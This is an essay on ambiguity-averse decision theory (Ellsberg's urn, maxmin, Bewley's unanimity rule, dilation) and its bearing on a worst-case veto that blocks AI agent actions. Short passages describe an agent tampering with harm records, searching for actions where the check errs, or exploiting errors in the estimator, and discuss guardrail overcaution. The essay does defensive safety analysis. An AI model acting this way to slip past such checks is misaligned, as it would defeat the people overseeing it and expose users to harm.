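# Is ambiguity-averse decision making a sound basis for vetoing AI actions?

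## Ambiguity, ambiguity aversion and the maxmin rule

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard rule needs a probability for every outcome that matters, but sometimes nobody has one, because there are no past cases to count or because several rival accounts of the situation fit the evidence about equally well. Decision theorists call uncertainty about which probabilities are right "ambiguity", and distinguish it from risk, where the probabilities are known, as with a fair die. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over comparable options with unknown ones.

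Some proposals for controlling AI systems include a check that blocks an action if any credible hypothesis about the world predicts too much harm from it, even if all the others predict that the action is safe. In these proposals, a hypothesis is a complete probabilistic account of how the world produces observations and harm. Economists have studied a similar rule, maxmin expected utility, since the 1980s, and they still disagree about whether a rational person would follow it.

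### Expected utility and the sure-thing principle

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how good it is, and an option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Suppose a person owns 100 and faces a one-in-five chance of a loss that would leave her with 25, and that the utility of an amount is its square root. Going uninsured has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, the same as owning 81 for certain. So she would pay up to 19 for full insurance, even though the average loss is only 15. In this theory, such risk aversion comes entirely from the shape of the utility function, which flattens as the amounts grow.

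The calculation needs probabilities, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that they can be derived from a person's own preferences. Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009) set out his theorem in *Decision theory under uncertainty*. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a probability distribution over states of the world and a utility function over outcomes such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The distribution represents her beliefs, which can be very odd as long as they obey the laws of probability.

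Under Savage's central axiom, the sure-thing principle, a state of the world in which two options give the same result should not affect the choice between them. Etner and colleagues illustrate it with four states. One option pays 1 and 5 in the first two states, the other pays −3 and 8, and both pay −4 and 3 in the last two. Whichever option a person prefers, she should still prefer it if the shared payments change from −4 and 3 to 5 and 6. The principle is hard to dispute in the abstract, since her choice makes no difference to what she gets in the last two states.

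### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people have no wish to follow Savage. His best-known case is an urn with balls of three colours. In the version that Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use, the urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other eighty are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and four bets pay as follows, in dollars:

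| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 (black) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| f2 (red) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| f3 (black or yellow) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| f4 (red or yellow) | 0 | 10 | 10 |

People usually choose f1 over f2 and f4 over f3, and the reason they give is that they prefer known odds. The chance of black is exactly 1/3, while the chance of red could be anything from 0 to 2/3. In the second pair, f4 wins with a chance of exactly 2/3, and f3 with a chance somewhere between 1/3 and 1.

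No single probability distribution P fits both choices:

- f1 over f2 requires P(black) > P(red).
- f4 over f3 requires P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow), and so P(red) > P(black).

The choices also break the sure-thing principle. In the yellow column, f1 and f2 both pay nothing, and f3 and f4 both pay 10. In the other columns, f1 pays the same as f3, and f2 the same as f4. Under the principle, anyone who prefers f1 to f2 should therefore prefer f3 to f4.

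Risk aversion cannot explain this. All four bets have the same two prizes, so under expected utility the better bet is always the one with the better chance of winning, whatever the shape of the utility function. A flattening utility curve changes how much a person would pay for a one-in-three chance of 10 dollars, but it gives her no reason to prefer a known third to an unknown chance that might as easily lie above a third as below it. Someone who is not risk-averse, because she is indifferent between 5 dollars in hand and a fair coin flip for 10, could still pay to swap a bet on red for a bet on black.

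### The maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed an explanation. A person in front of such an urn has too little information to settle on one distribution, so she considers a set of them. Being averse to uncertainty, she values each bet at the lowest expected utility it has anywhere in the set. For an option f, a utility function u and a set 𝒫 of probability distributions:

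$$V(f)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} E_P[u(f)]$$

Here E_P[u(f)] is the expected utility of f under the distribution P. The person chooses the option with the highest V, so she maximises the minimum expected utility. If the set contains only one distribution, the formula is ordinary expected utility.

For the urn, let 𝒫 contain every distribution in which black has a 1/3 chance. If 10 dollars has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, expected utility equals the chance of winning.

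| Bet | Chance of winning across the set | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|
| f1 (black) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| f2 (red) | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| f3 (black or yellow) | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| f4 (red or yellow) | 2/3 | 2/3 |

So the rule ranks f1 above f2 and f4 above f3, as in the usual choices. It avoids the contradiction because the worst case changes from bet to bet. The worst case for f2 is an urn with no red balls, while the worst case for f3 is a different urn, in which all eighty unknown balls are red.

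The set can be narrower than this. In *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) do the same calculation with the colours swapped and point out that any range that extends from below 1/3 to above it produces the same pattern. For instance, if the chance of red lies between 1/4 and 5/12, the four values are 1/3, 1/4, 7/12 and 2/3.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences follow the maxmin formula, for some set and some utility function, exactly when they satisfy a particular list of axioms. Most of these axioms are standard, but a person who chooses this way gives up the full independence axiom, which implies the sure-thing principle. Under independence, someone who prefers f to g must also prefer a mixture of f with any third option h to the same mixture of g with h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only where h has the same payoff in every state. They also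 add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two options is at least as good as either if the person is indifferent between them.

The urn shows why someone might want that. A bet on red and a bet on yellow each have a maxmin value of 0. If a fair coin decides which of the two bets she holds, she wins half the time when the ball is not black, whatever the mix of red and yellow. Her chance of winning is then exactly 1/3, so the coin hedges against the ambiguity. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to full independence because it ignores hedging.

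It is harder to say what the set of distributions represents. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, discusses an often-cited objection to the maxmin rule that uses an urn of black and white balls in wholly unknown proportions. If the set contains every distribution that the evidence allows, a bet on black from this urn has a maxmin value of 0. It then ranks below a bet on black from an urn known to hold one black ball and ninety-nine white ones, which seems absurdly cautious. A defender can reply that the set may be narrower, but the rule gives no way to tell whether it is narrower because the person has further beliefs about the urn or because she tolerates uncertainty well. Of two people with the same utility function, the one with the larger set is more ambiguity-averse, so the set reflects both what she believes and how much uncertainty she will accept. Hill counts this as a possible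 drawback in public decisions, where experts are supposed to supply the facts and other people the values. (The smooth model of ambiguity aversion, a later alternative, separates the two.) Choosing the set for the maxmin rule is therefore in part a decision about how cautious to be.

### The unanimity rule

Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) uses the same kind of set in a second rule, but drops the assumption that a person can rank every pair of options. Under this unanimity rule, she prefers f to g only if f has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. If f is better under some distributions and g under others, she has no preference between them. She must still do something, so Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that she stays with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution.

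The unanimity rule doesn't rank the bets in either of Ellsberg's pairs. Red is a better bet than black if more than forty of the balls are red and a worse one if fewer are, and the set contains both possibilities. The same goes for f3 and f4. So a person's choice depends on which ticket she already holds. If someone offers to exchange her ticket on red for one on black, or the reverse, she keeps the one she has. Under the maxmin rule, she would end up with black in both cases.

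Hill describes the two rules as complementary. The maxmin rule ranks all options but can violate the sure-thing principle, whereas the unanimity rule satisfies that principle but can leave some options unranked. In practice they often agree. If the status quo has the same expected utility under every distribution in the set, an alternative's lowest expected utility is above that amount exactly when all of its expected utilities are, so both rules lead to the same decision about whether to leave the status quo. They can differ only when the status quo is itself ambiguous, like the ticket on red.

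Inertia does more than break ties. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, explains that Bewley introduced the status quo to prevent a person with gaps in her preferences from making a series of inconsistent choices. The narrower her range of probabilities, the more alternatives she can compare with the status quo, and the more readily she will leave it. The rule doesn't help her choose among several alternatives that all beat the status quo.

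Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, combine the two rules. They call a choice objectively rational if the person can convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that she is wrong. They represent objective rationality by unanimity and subjective rationality by maxmin, using the same set of distributions for both. Maxmin then ranks the options that unanimity leaves unranked. This result depends on a strong assumption they call Caution. If the person has no compelling reason to prefer an uncertain option to a certain one, she must find the certain one at least as good. They concede that this is extreme if the set represents only hard evidence, and they mention ways to relax it.

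### What people choose and what they ought to choose

The descriptive claim that people make Ellsberg's choices is well supported. Machina and Siniscalchi review experiments going back to around 1960, which found broadly the same result among students, business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and managers. In one series, Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson varied the share of the known colour between 20 and 50 per cent. Violations of the sure-thing principle peaked at 33 per cent, much as one would expect if people were weighing known odds against unknown ones.

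People are not always averse to ambiguity, so a rule that always goes by the worst case does not fully describe their choices. They tend to dislike ambiguity about a small chance of loss, but many like it about a small chance of gain, presumably because the true odds might be better. Hill notes that people also tend to bet on the unknown urn when the urns have ten colours instead of two. The aversion shrinks a good deal when people price each bet separately instead of comparing two side by side.

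Ellsberg cared about the separate, normative question of whether people are right to choose this way. He put his bets to leading decision theorists and let them think it over. Some, including Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto", as Machina and Siniscalchi quote him. Savage broke his own axioms and stood by his choices. This gives ambiguity aversion some support, because even Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who criticise it, accept a test on which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after seeing it analysed. Most people who commit an ordinary fallacy of probability are embarrassed once someone explains it to them, but several of Ellsberg's subjects, who understood the axioms as well as anyone, were not embarrassed by their choices.

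Howard Raiffa, another of the theorists Ellsberg tested, replied with an argument about coin flips. Someone who prefers f1 to f2 and f4 to f3 should presumably prefer a coin flip between f1 and f4 to a coin flip between f2 and f3. But each coin flip gives exactly an even chance of the prize, whatever the colour of the ball, so there is no reason to prefer either. Raiffa concluded that these views could not all be kept. The weak point is the step from preferring the individual bets to preferring the coin flip between them. This is the independence axiom again, and an ambiguity-averse person has a reason to reject it here, because the coin flip hedges f2 against f3, while f1 and f4 already had known odds. On the maxmin formula both coin flips are worth 1/2, and there is no inconsistency. Raiffa's argument will persuade people who already accept independence, but I doubt it should persuade anyone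 else.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein hold that Ellsberg's choices over a single draw are a mistake. Outside the laboratory, they argue, a person who offers a bet at undisclosed odds may have arranged them to her own advantage, and people carry a sensible wariness of such offers over to an urn that nobody has rigged. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, argues that rationality does not require a person to attach a probability to everything, and nothing known about the urn singles out one number for red. Critics of ambiguity aversion can point to little harm in a one-off choice, since the maxmin rule never leads anyone to an option that does worse than another in every state. Their stronger objections concern choices that people make in stages, as information comes in.

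## How a worst-case veto over AI actions works

A guardrail checks what an AI agent proposes to do before the action takes effect. In today's coding agents, an automated reviewer usually judges each action directly. The classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI's Codex agent has a similar reviewer that applies a written policy. Such judgements can be wrong. In *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), models labelled 324 proposed computer actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and the best model was right 79.9 per cent of the time.

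The worst-case veto is a proposed guardrail that comes with a proof. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) looked for an upper limit on the true probability that an action causes harm, even though nobody knows which account of the world is true. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio wants such a limit for every action because safety tests before release are only spot checks. A system that passes them may still behave badly in conditions the testers did not think of, or it may have passed because it recognised the test. A check that runs each time the agent proposes an action deals with the situation the agent is actually in.

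### From hypotheses to a verdict

The guardrail starts with a list of hypotheses, which Bengio and colleagues call theories. Each theory assigns probabilities to what the guardrail might observe and to harm from each action the agent might take. Designers can define harm however they like, but it is a yes-or-no event, so all harmful outcomes count equally.

In the simplest case, a hypothesis gives the probability that an action leads to each possible next state of the world, and a safety specification gives the probability that each state is harmful. Multiplying the two probabilities for each state and adding up the results gives the action's harm probability. For example, if an action has a 0.1 probability of shutting down a server, a shutdown has a 0.3 probability of being harmful, and no other outcome can be harmful, the action's harm probability is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

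The hypotheses can also cover uncertainty about how to interpret the specification. Two hypotheses might include the same predictions about what will happen to the server but differ on whether it counts as harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sketches a guardrail that would block an action if its probability of harm crosses a threshold, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals.

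Every hypothesis has a prior probability before any data come in. After each observation, the guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the updated probabilities are the posterior. When the agent proposes an action, the veto takes three steps:

1. Find the credible set, meaning the hypotheses with enough posterior probability to take seriously.
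2. Find the highest harm probability that any hypothesis in the set gives to the action.
3. Reject the action if that number is above the harm threshold C, and otherwise let it through.

After a rejection the system abstains, which means that it does nothing or carries out a fixed fallback.

The credible set has an exact definition. Rank the hypotheses from the most to the least probable, and write wₙ for the posterior of the one in place n. With a set parameter α between 0 and 1, that hypothesis belongs to the set if

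$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n)$$

Each hypothesis in the set therefore has a posterior at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all likelier hypotheses. Suppose four hypotheses have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. If α is 0.1, only the first two qualify, because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98, the sum of the first three posteriors. Lowering α to 0.05 adds the third. The most probable hypothesis always qualifies, so the set is never empty.

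The next example is only an illustration, but it shows how much the worst case can matter. An agent proposes to delete some old files from a company's server. Under hypothesis A, nobody uses the files, and the probability of harm is 0.001. Under hypothesis B, another program still depends on them, and the probability of harm is 0.5. The evidence strongly favours A, which has a posterior of 0.99 against 0.01 for B. The average harm probability, weighted by the posterior, is

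$$0.99\times 0.001+0.01\times 0.5\approx 0.006$$

With a harm threshold of C = 0.01, the verdict depends on the rule:

| Rule | Harm probability it uses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average-harm veto | 0.006 | Allow |
| Worst-case veto, α = 0.01 | 0.5 | Reject |
| Worst-case veto, α = 0.02 | 0.001 | Allow |

B is in the credible set and blocks the deletion at any α up to 0.01. At α = 0.02, B is no longer in the set, and only A's estimate is left.

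### The committee argument

Bengio and colleagues use a story about a committee to explain why a hypothesis with a 1 per cent chance of being right should be enough to veto an action. The committee's members are all wise, and their theories of the world fit the available data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which.

Averaging the members' harm probabilities gives each member an equal vote, which works well enough if most members agree with the one who is right. If they don't, the average can be far too low. Suppose nine of ten members put the probability of harm at zero and the tenth puts it at 0.3. The average is 0.03, but if the tenth member has the correct theory, the true probability is 0.3. Using the highest estimate avoids this error, because the true probability is at most 0.3 whichever member is right.

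In practice, some hypotheses fit the data better than others, so the veto ignores any whose posterior probability has fallen too low. The remaining hypotheses form the credible set. Within this set, posterior probability no longer matters, so B would block the deletion whether its probability was 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

The argument shows that the highest estimate, unlike the average, is an upper limit on the true probability, but not that a designer should want an upper limit. If each of the ten members has a one-in-ten chance of being right, harm will follow about 3 per cent of such actions in the long run, as the average predicts. The reason to use the highest estimate must therefore be either doubt about those weights or a view that approving a dangerous action is worse than its average harm suggests. Researchers in the same programme have used both approaches. *Safety from Honesty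 in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its guardrail on a single posterior prediction of harm.

### The guarantee for independent data

The committee argument assumes that the correct theory is on the committee. Mathematical results give conditions under which this holds. The easier results are for independent data, where every observation is a separate draw from the same distribution, like repeated rolls of a die. The hypotheses must all be different, there must be a finite or countable number of them, and the true one must have a prior probability above zero. Under these conditions, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis tends to 1 as data accumulate. Bengio and colleagues derive this from a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949.

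The guardrail for this setting does not need a credible set. It picks the hypothesis for which the posterior multiplied by the harm probability is largest, which will be one that is both fairly plausible and fairly alarming. From some point on, the harm probability under that hypothesis is at least as high as the true one. The proof takes one line. Write w\* and h\* for the posterior and harm probability of the true hypothesis, and w̃ and h̃ for those of the chosen one. Once the truth has the highest posterior of all,

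$$w^{*}\,\tilde h\;\ge\;\tilde w\,\tilde h\;\ge\;w^{*}\,h^{*}$$

The first inequality holds because no posterior is higher than w\*, and the second because the chosen hypothesis has the largest product. Dividing by w\* gives h̃ ≥ h\*.

In the file example, the products are about 0.001 for A and 0.005 for B, so this guardrail also relies on B and rejects the deletion. It would switch to A if B's posterior fell below about 0.2 per cent. A hypothesis that predicted less harm than B would lose its influence at a higher posterior, whereas the credible set has the same entry requirement for all hypotheses, however much harm they predict.

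This guarantee has a serious gap, because the designer cannot tell when "some point" has arrived. The wait depends on how differently the hypotheses predict the data. Suppose a coin is fair, and a false hypothesis that starts out as probable as the truth puts the chance of heads at 0.9. The expected log odds in favour of the truth reach the equivalent of 100 to 1 after about 9 tosses. If the false hypothesis instead puts the chance at 0.6, that takes about 226 tosses. Two hypotheses that differ only about rare events could take far longer to tell apart.

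The result also gives little reason to prefer the worst case to the average. As the posterior probability of the true hypothesis approaches 1, the average harm probability also approaches the true one, because the gap between them is at most the posterior probability of the false hypotheses. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for an agent, because its observations depend on its actions, and its actions change as it learns.

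### The guarantee for other data

The main result allows each observation to depend on everything that came before. In this setting, the guardrail may never identify the true hypothesis, however much data it collects. Bengio and colleagues describe two hypotheses about harm. Under the true one, H = 1 means that harm has occurred, and under its rival, H = 1 means that something has recorded that harm occurred. As long as the recording works properly, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. An agent that tampered with the records would cause harm under the first hypothesis and prevent it under the second.

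An advantage of the worst-case veto here is that it does not depend on identifying the right hypothesis, because both are very likely to stay in the credible set if α is small enough. If the true hypothesis treats tampering as harmful and predicts it with a high enough probability, the veto blocks the first attempt. Averaging would permanently weight the two hypotheses by their priors, so it might allow the tampering if the true hypothesis had a low prior.

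Even where the truth does not win, its posterior is unlikely to fall very far. To see why, let W be 1 divided by the posterior of the truth, so that W is large when the truth looks implausible. Suppose the truth is a fair coin, the only rival is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and each starts at 0.5, so W starts at 2. If the first toss is heads, the posterior of the truth falls to about 0.36 and W rises to 2.8. If it is tails, the posterior rises to about 0.83 and W falls to 1.2. The two results are equally likely because the coin is fair, so the average value of W after the toss is still 2.

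This is no accident of the numbers. Write Pⱼ(z) for the probability that hypothesis j gives to the next observation z, wⱼ for its current posterior, and P\*(z) and w\* for those of the truth. The expected value of W after the next observation is

$$\sum_z P^{*}(z)\,\frac{\sum_j w_j P_j(z)}{w^{*}\,P^{*}(z)}=\frac{1}{w^{*}}\sum_j w_j\sum_z P_j(z)=\frac{1}{w^{*}}$$

The true probability P\*(z) cancels, and each hypothesis's probabilities add up to 1, as do the posteriors, which leaves the present value of W. If an observation has zero probability under the true hypothesis but not under a rival, its term drops out of the first sum and W falls on average. Misleading data can push W up, but on average it never rises. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.

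Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. An investor buys at the starting price and plans to sell if the price ever reaches 20 times that amount. If the chance of this were greater than 1 in 20, she would make money on average, which is impossible if the price does not rise on average. So the chance is at most 1 in 20. The general form of this argument is Ville's inequality, from 1939. For any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that the posterior of the truth ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ. For example, if the truth has a prior of 0.2, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its posterior never falls below 0.01.

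No better limit holds in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the first observation is either 0 or 1. The false hypothesis predicts a 1 with certainty, while the true hypothesis gives it a probability of only δ. After that, the two make identical predictions. If the first observation is a 1 and the true hypothesis has a small prior, its posterior probability falls to about δ times that prior, and no later evidence can raise it.

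The step from here to the veto is short. Any hypothesis with a posterior of at least α is in the credible set, because the total on the right-hand side of the set's definition can't exceed 1. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth is in the set at all times. Whenever the truth is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true one:

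$$h^{*}(a)\;\le\;\max_{i\,\in\,\text{credible set}} h_i(a)\quad\text{for every action } a \text{ at every time}$$

Here hᵢ(a) is the harm probability of action a under hypothesis i, and h\*(a) is the true one.

The guarantee covers all actions together. An agent could propose a million actions, chosen in any way it liked, without raising the probability δ that the limit fails. This is useful because a capable agent might otherwise search for an action where the check is wrong. However, the guarantee assumes that the guardrail calculates every probability exactly. In practice a neural network would estimate the probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for its errors and how to stop the agent from learning to exploit them.

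They also prove a limit for general data that does not use the credible set. The limit is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, as in the independent case, divided by δ times the prior of the truth. It is often useless because the divisor is so small. For the deletion of the files, the largest product is 0.005. With δ at 0.05 and a prior of 0.02 on the truth, the divisor is 0.001, so the limit on the probability of harm is 5, which is no constraint because a probability cannot exceed 1.

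### What the designer has to choose

The condition on α contains a number that nobody knows, the prior of the true hypothesis. A designer can choose α and can choose a method for assigning priors, but cannot look up which hypothesis is true and check what prior it received. The guarantee is therefore conditional. If the truth has a prior of p, the probability that it ever leaves the credible set is at most α/p:

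| Prior of the truth | α = 0.01 | α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.0002 | no guarantee | 50% |

Small priors are likely when the list of hypotheses is rich enough. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* favours a prior that shrinks exponentially with the length of a hypothesis's description. Ten extra bits cut the prior by a factor of 1,024, and twenty cut it by a factor of about a million. If the true account of the world is complicated, α therefore has to be tiny.

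The drawback of a smaller α is that it lets in more hypotheses, any one of which can block an action. In Bengio and colleagues' simulation, the veto's behaviour depended heavily on α. No choice of α helps if the true hypothesis is not on the list.

The harm threshold C applies to one action at a time, so the risk can add up over many actions. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions with a harm probability of 0.1 each have about a 93 per cent chance of causing harm at least once. Even at C = 0.01, 25 actions right at the threshold would have about a 22 per cent chance. A designer who wants to limit the harm from a whole project must set C well below the acceptable risk for the project.

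### The veto as a maxmin choice

The veto does not mention utility, but it gives the same verdicts as the maxmin rule if harm has a utility of −1 and the absence of harm has a utility of 0. The expected utility of an action under a hypothesis is then minus its harm probability. Suppose also that abstention has a known value of −C, whichever hypothesis is true. The maxmin rule compares the action's lowest expected utility with that value, and it finds the action at least as good when

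$$\min_i\,[-h_i(a)]\ge -C,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad \max_i h_i(a)\le C$$

where i runs over the credible set. This is the condition for the veto to let the action through. For the files, the maxmin rule compares −0.5 with −0.01 and abstains. (If the two values are equal, the veto allows the action.) Gilboa and Schmeidler's sets also contain all mixtures of their members, but that makes no difference here, because the harm probability under a mixture is never higher than under the most alarming member.

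The value −C represents how bad the designer considers it to go without the action. It does not mean that abstaining causes harm with probability C. A designer who sets C at 0.01 treats losing the action as exactly as bad as a 1% chance of harm. C is the same for every action, whether useful or pointless.

With abstention as the status quo and ties going to the action, the unanimity rule gives the same verdict, because abstention has the same value under every hypothesis. Gilboa and colleagues' Default to Certainty axiom, a slightly stronger version of Caution, closely fits the veto. Under this axiom, a person takes the certain option unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every distribution in the set. They proved that anyone who extends the unanimity rule to a complete, transitive and continuous ranking, while respecting its verdicts and satisfying this axiom, must use maxmin.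 So a designer who would accept the veto at every threshold has in effect accepted a maxmin ranking of actions by harm, because the lowest threshold C at which an action gets through is its worst-case harm probability.

All this depends on abstention having a fixed value, and sometimes it doesn't have one. Suppose that under B the server's disk is nearly full, so leaving the files alone causes harm with probability 0.6, while under A leaving them alone is safe. If we score both options by their actual harm probabilities, the maxmin rule now favours deletion, which has a worst-case harm probability of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for leaving the files alone. The unanimity rule favours leaving the files, because under A deletion is slightly riskier. The veto also blocks the deletion, but only because it leaves out the possible effects of abstaining.

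A comparison with known odds shows that the veto is averse to ambiguity, not just cautious about harm. Suppose the agent proposes a second action with a harm probability of 0.006 under both A and B, which is very slightly higher than the deletion's average harm probability. The veto allows this action and rejects the deletion, the same pattern as in Ellsberg's urn, though the only important difference is that the hypotheses disagree about the deletion. A lower threshold would make the guardrail more cautious about harm in general, but it would not by itself produce this difference.

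The veto only removes options, and the agent chooses among the rest by whatever goals it has, so the whole system is still not a maxmin agent. In infra-Bayesianism, by contrast, the worst case determines the whole choice. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that choose the policy with the best guaranteed value across a set of admissible possibilities.

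### An argument against the veto

The link with maxmin opens the veto to an objection with three premises:

1. The worst-case veto is an ambiguity-averse way of choosing.
2. Ambiguity-averse choice has known anomalies. It can lead people to reverse their own plans, refuse free information and fail to act.
3. These anomalies are defects in a guardrail.

If all three are true, ambiguity aversion looks like a poor basis for blocking an AI system's actions.

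The first premise holds for a single decision, as the comparison with known odds shows. The second comes from work on people, much of which concerns a person who keeps the same set of distributions and updates each one as she learns. In the guardrail, by contrast, posterior weights decide which hypotheses are in the set, so hypotheses can leave and return as evidence arrives. An anomaly in the maxmin literature might therefore be milder or worse in the veto, or arise in a different way.

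The third premise is the most doubtful. By Bengio and colleagues' theorem, as long as the truth stays in the credible set, every action that passes has a true harm probability of at most C, whether or not the guardrail's verdicts would make sense as one person's preferences. The proof uses Bayes' rule and Ville's inequality, and it would still be valid if the verdicts violated all of Savage's axioms, so showing that the verdicts are incoherent does not refute the theorem.

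But the theorem is weak support for using the veto, because a guardrail that rejected every action would also satisfy it. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, since some simple hypotheses that fit any amount of data might still class harmless actions as harmful. The guarantee also doesn't cover wasted work or useful information that the system never collects. A guardrail may not need consistent preferences any more than a fuse does, but people would still replace one that kept blocking actions for no good reason. The third premise therefore needs a separate case for each anomaly, based on how much it would harm the people who rely on the guardrail.

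## Approvals that reverse as evidence arrives

People who follow the maxmin rule sometimes drop a plan they judged best at the start, and they can foresee doing so. A guardrail with a worst-case veto can likewise approve an action and then reject it after receiving a piece of evidence, even though it would have rejected the action whatever the evidence had shown.

### A coin toss that ends in a veto

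A made-up case shows how this happens. A company has two servers, numbered 0 and 1, and an important job runs on one of them. An AI agent proposes to restart one server, chosen by a fair coin flip. Let X be the server the coin picks and Y the server running the job. The restart does harm with probability 0.02 if X = Y, and never otherwise.

The guardrail assigns a posterior of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses. Under hypothesis 0, the job is probably on server 0, so Y = 1 has probability 0.1. Under hypothesis 1, the job is probably on server 1, so Y = 1 has probability 0.9. The harm threshold C is 0.015.

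| Time of the check | Harm under hypothesis 0 | Harm under hypothesis 1 | Average | Highest | Worst-case veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Allow |
| After X = 0 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.018 | Reject |
| After X = 1 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.01 | 0.018 | Reject |

Before the toss, the coin has an even chance of picking the server with the job, wherever the job is, so both hypotheses give 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. Once the coin has picked server 1, the restart can do harm only if the job is there, so hypothesis 0 gives 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 and hypothesis 1 gives 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. If the coin picks server 0, the two figures swap. Both hypotheses gave each result a probability of one half, so the toss is no evidence for either. The posteriors stay at 0.5, and both hypotheses stay in the credible set.

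The average-harm veto allows the restart throughout. It could never reverse an approval after every possible result, because the average before an observation is itself a weighted average of the averages after it, and they can't all be higher. (A smooth ambiguity-averse rule can reverse here, but only for a narrower range of thresholds.)

Statisticians use the term dilation for this effect, in which a range of probabilities widens whatever the outcome of an observation. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman worked out in 1993 which sets of probabilities are prone to it. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes it as a uniform loss of precision, which conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having. In the server case, the toss matters a good deal under each hypothesis, but in opposite directions. The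 disagreement about the job makes no difference before the toss, because the good and bad results cancel out, but it matters afterwards, when only one result is left.

Dilation need not last. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, present it as a short-run phenomenon, whereas differing opinions merge in the long run. Suppose the company's logs record where the job ran on earlier days, and the days are independent. Each sighting on server 0 multiplies the odds in favour of hypothesis 0 by nine. With a set parameter α of 0.01, hypothesis 1 leaves the credible set once the logs contain three more sightings on server 0 than on server 1. From then on the coin is useful in the ordinary way, since the guardrail allows restarting server 1 and rejects restarting server 0.

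### Why two out of three is the most anyone can have

Two principles conflict in this example. Dynamic consistency means continuing to follow the plan judged best at the start. In decision theory, unlike in ethics, consequentialism means judging a choice only by what can still happen, ignoring branches that the evidence has ruled out. After X = 1, the guardrail is consequentialist because it evaluates only what restarting server 1 might do. It violates dynamic consistency by rejecting a restart that it had approved.

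The two principles never conflict under expected utility, because expected utility satisfies the sure-thing principle. Suppose a person wants to know whether she should prefer f or g after learning that an event E has occurred. Savage's method is to give both options the same payoff if E does not occur, then ask which she would have chosen before learning anything. This works only if her choice does not depend on what that shared payoff is, which the sure-thing principle guarantees.

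In Ellsberg's urn, an ambiguity-averse person can reverse her choice as evidence arrives. Suppose she will learn whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, will choose between a bet on black and a bet on red. If yellow pays nothing, her options at the start are f1 and f2, and she prefers black. If yellow pays 10, they are f3 and f4, and she prefers red. Once she learns that the ball is not yellow, the remaining choice is the same in both cases. If she is a consequentialist, she must choose the same colour in both, so she will break one of her two plans.

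The usual way to update a set of distributions is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately. After "not yellow", the chance of black lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of red between 0 and 2/3. Under the maxmin rule, she then bets on black, even when she had planned to bet on red.

Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism of ambiguity aversion, concludes that a theorist who would like a model to combine freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity, consequentialism, and dynamic consistency can have only two of the three, or a little of each. This is because consequentialism and dynamic consistency together are equivalent to the sure-thing principle combined with Savage's method of updating, and Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle.

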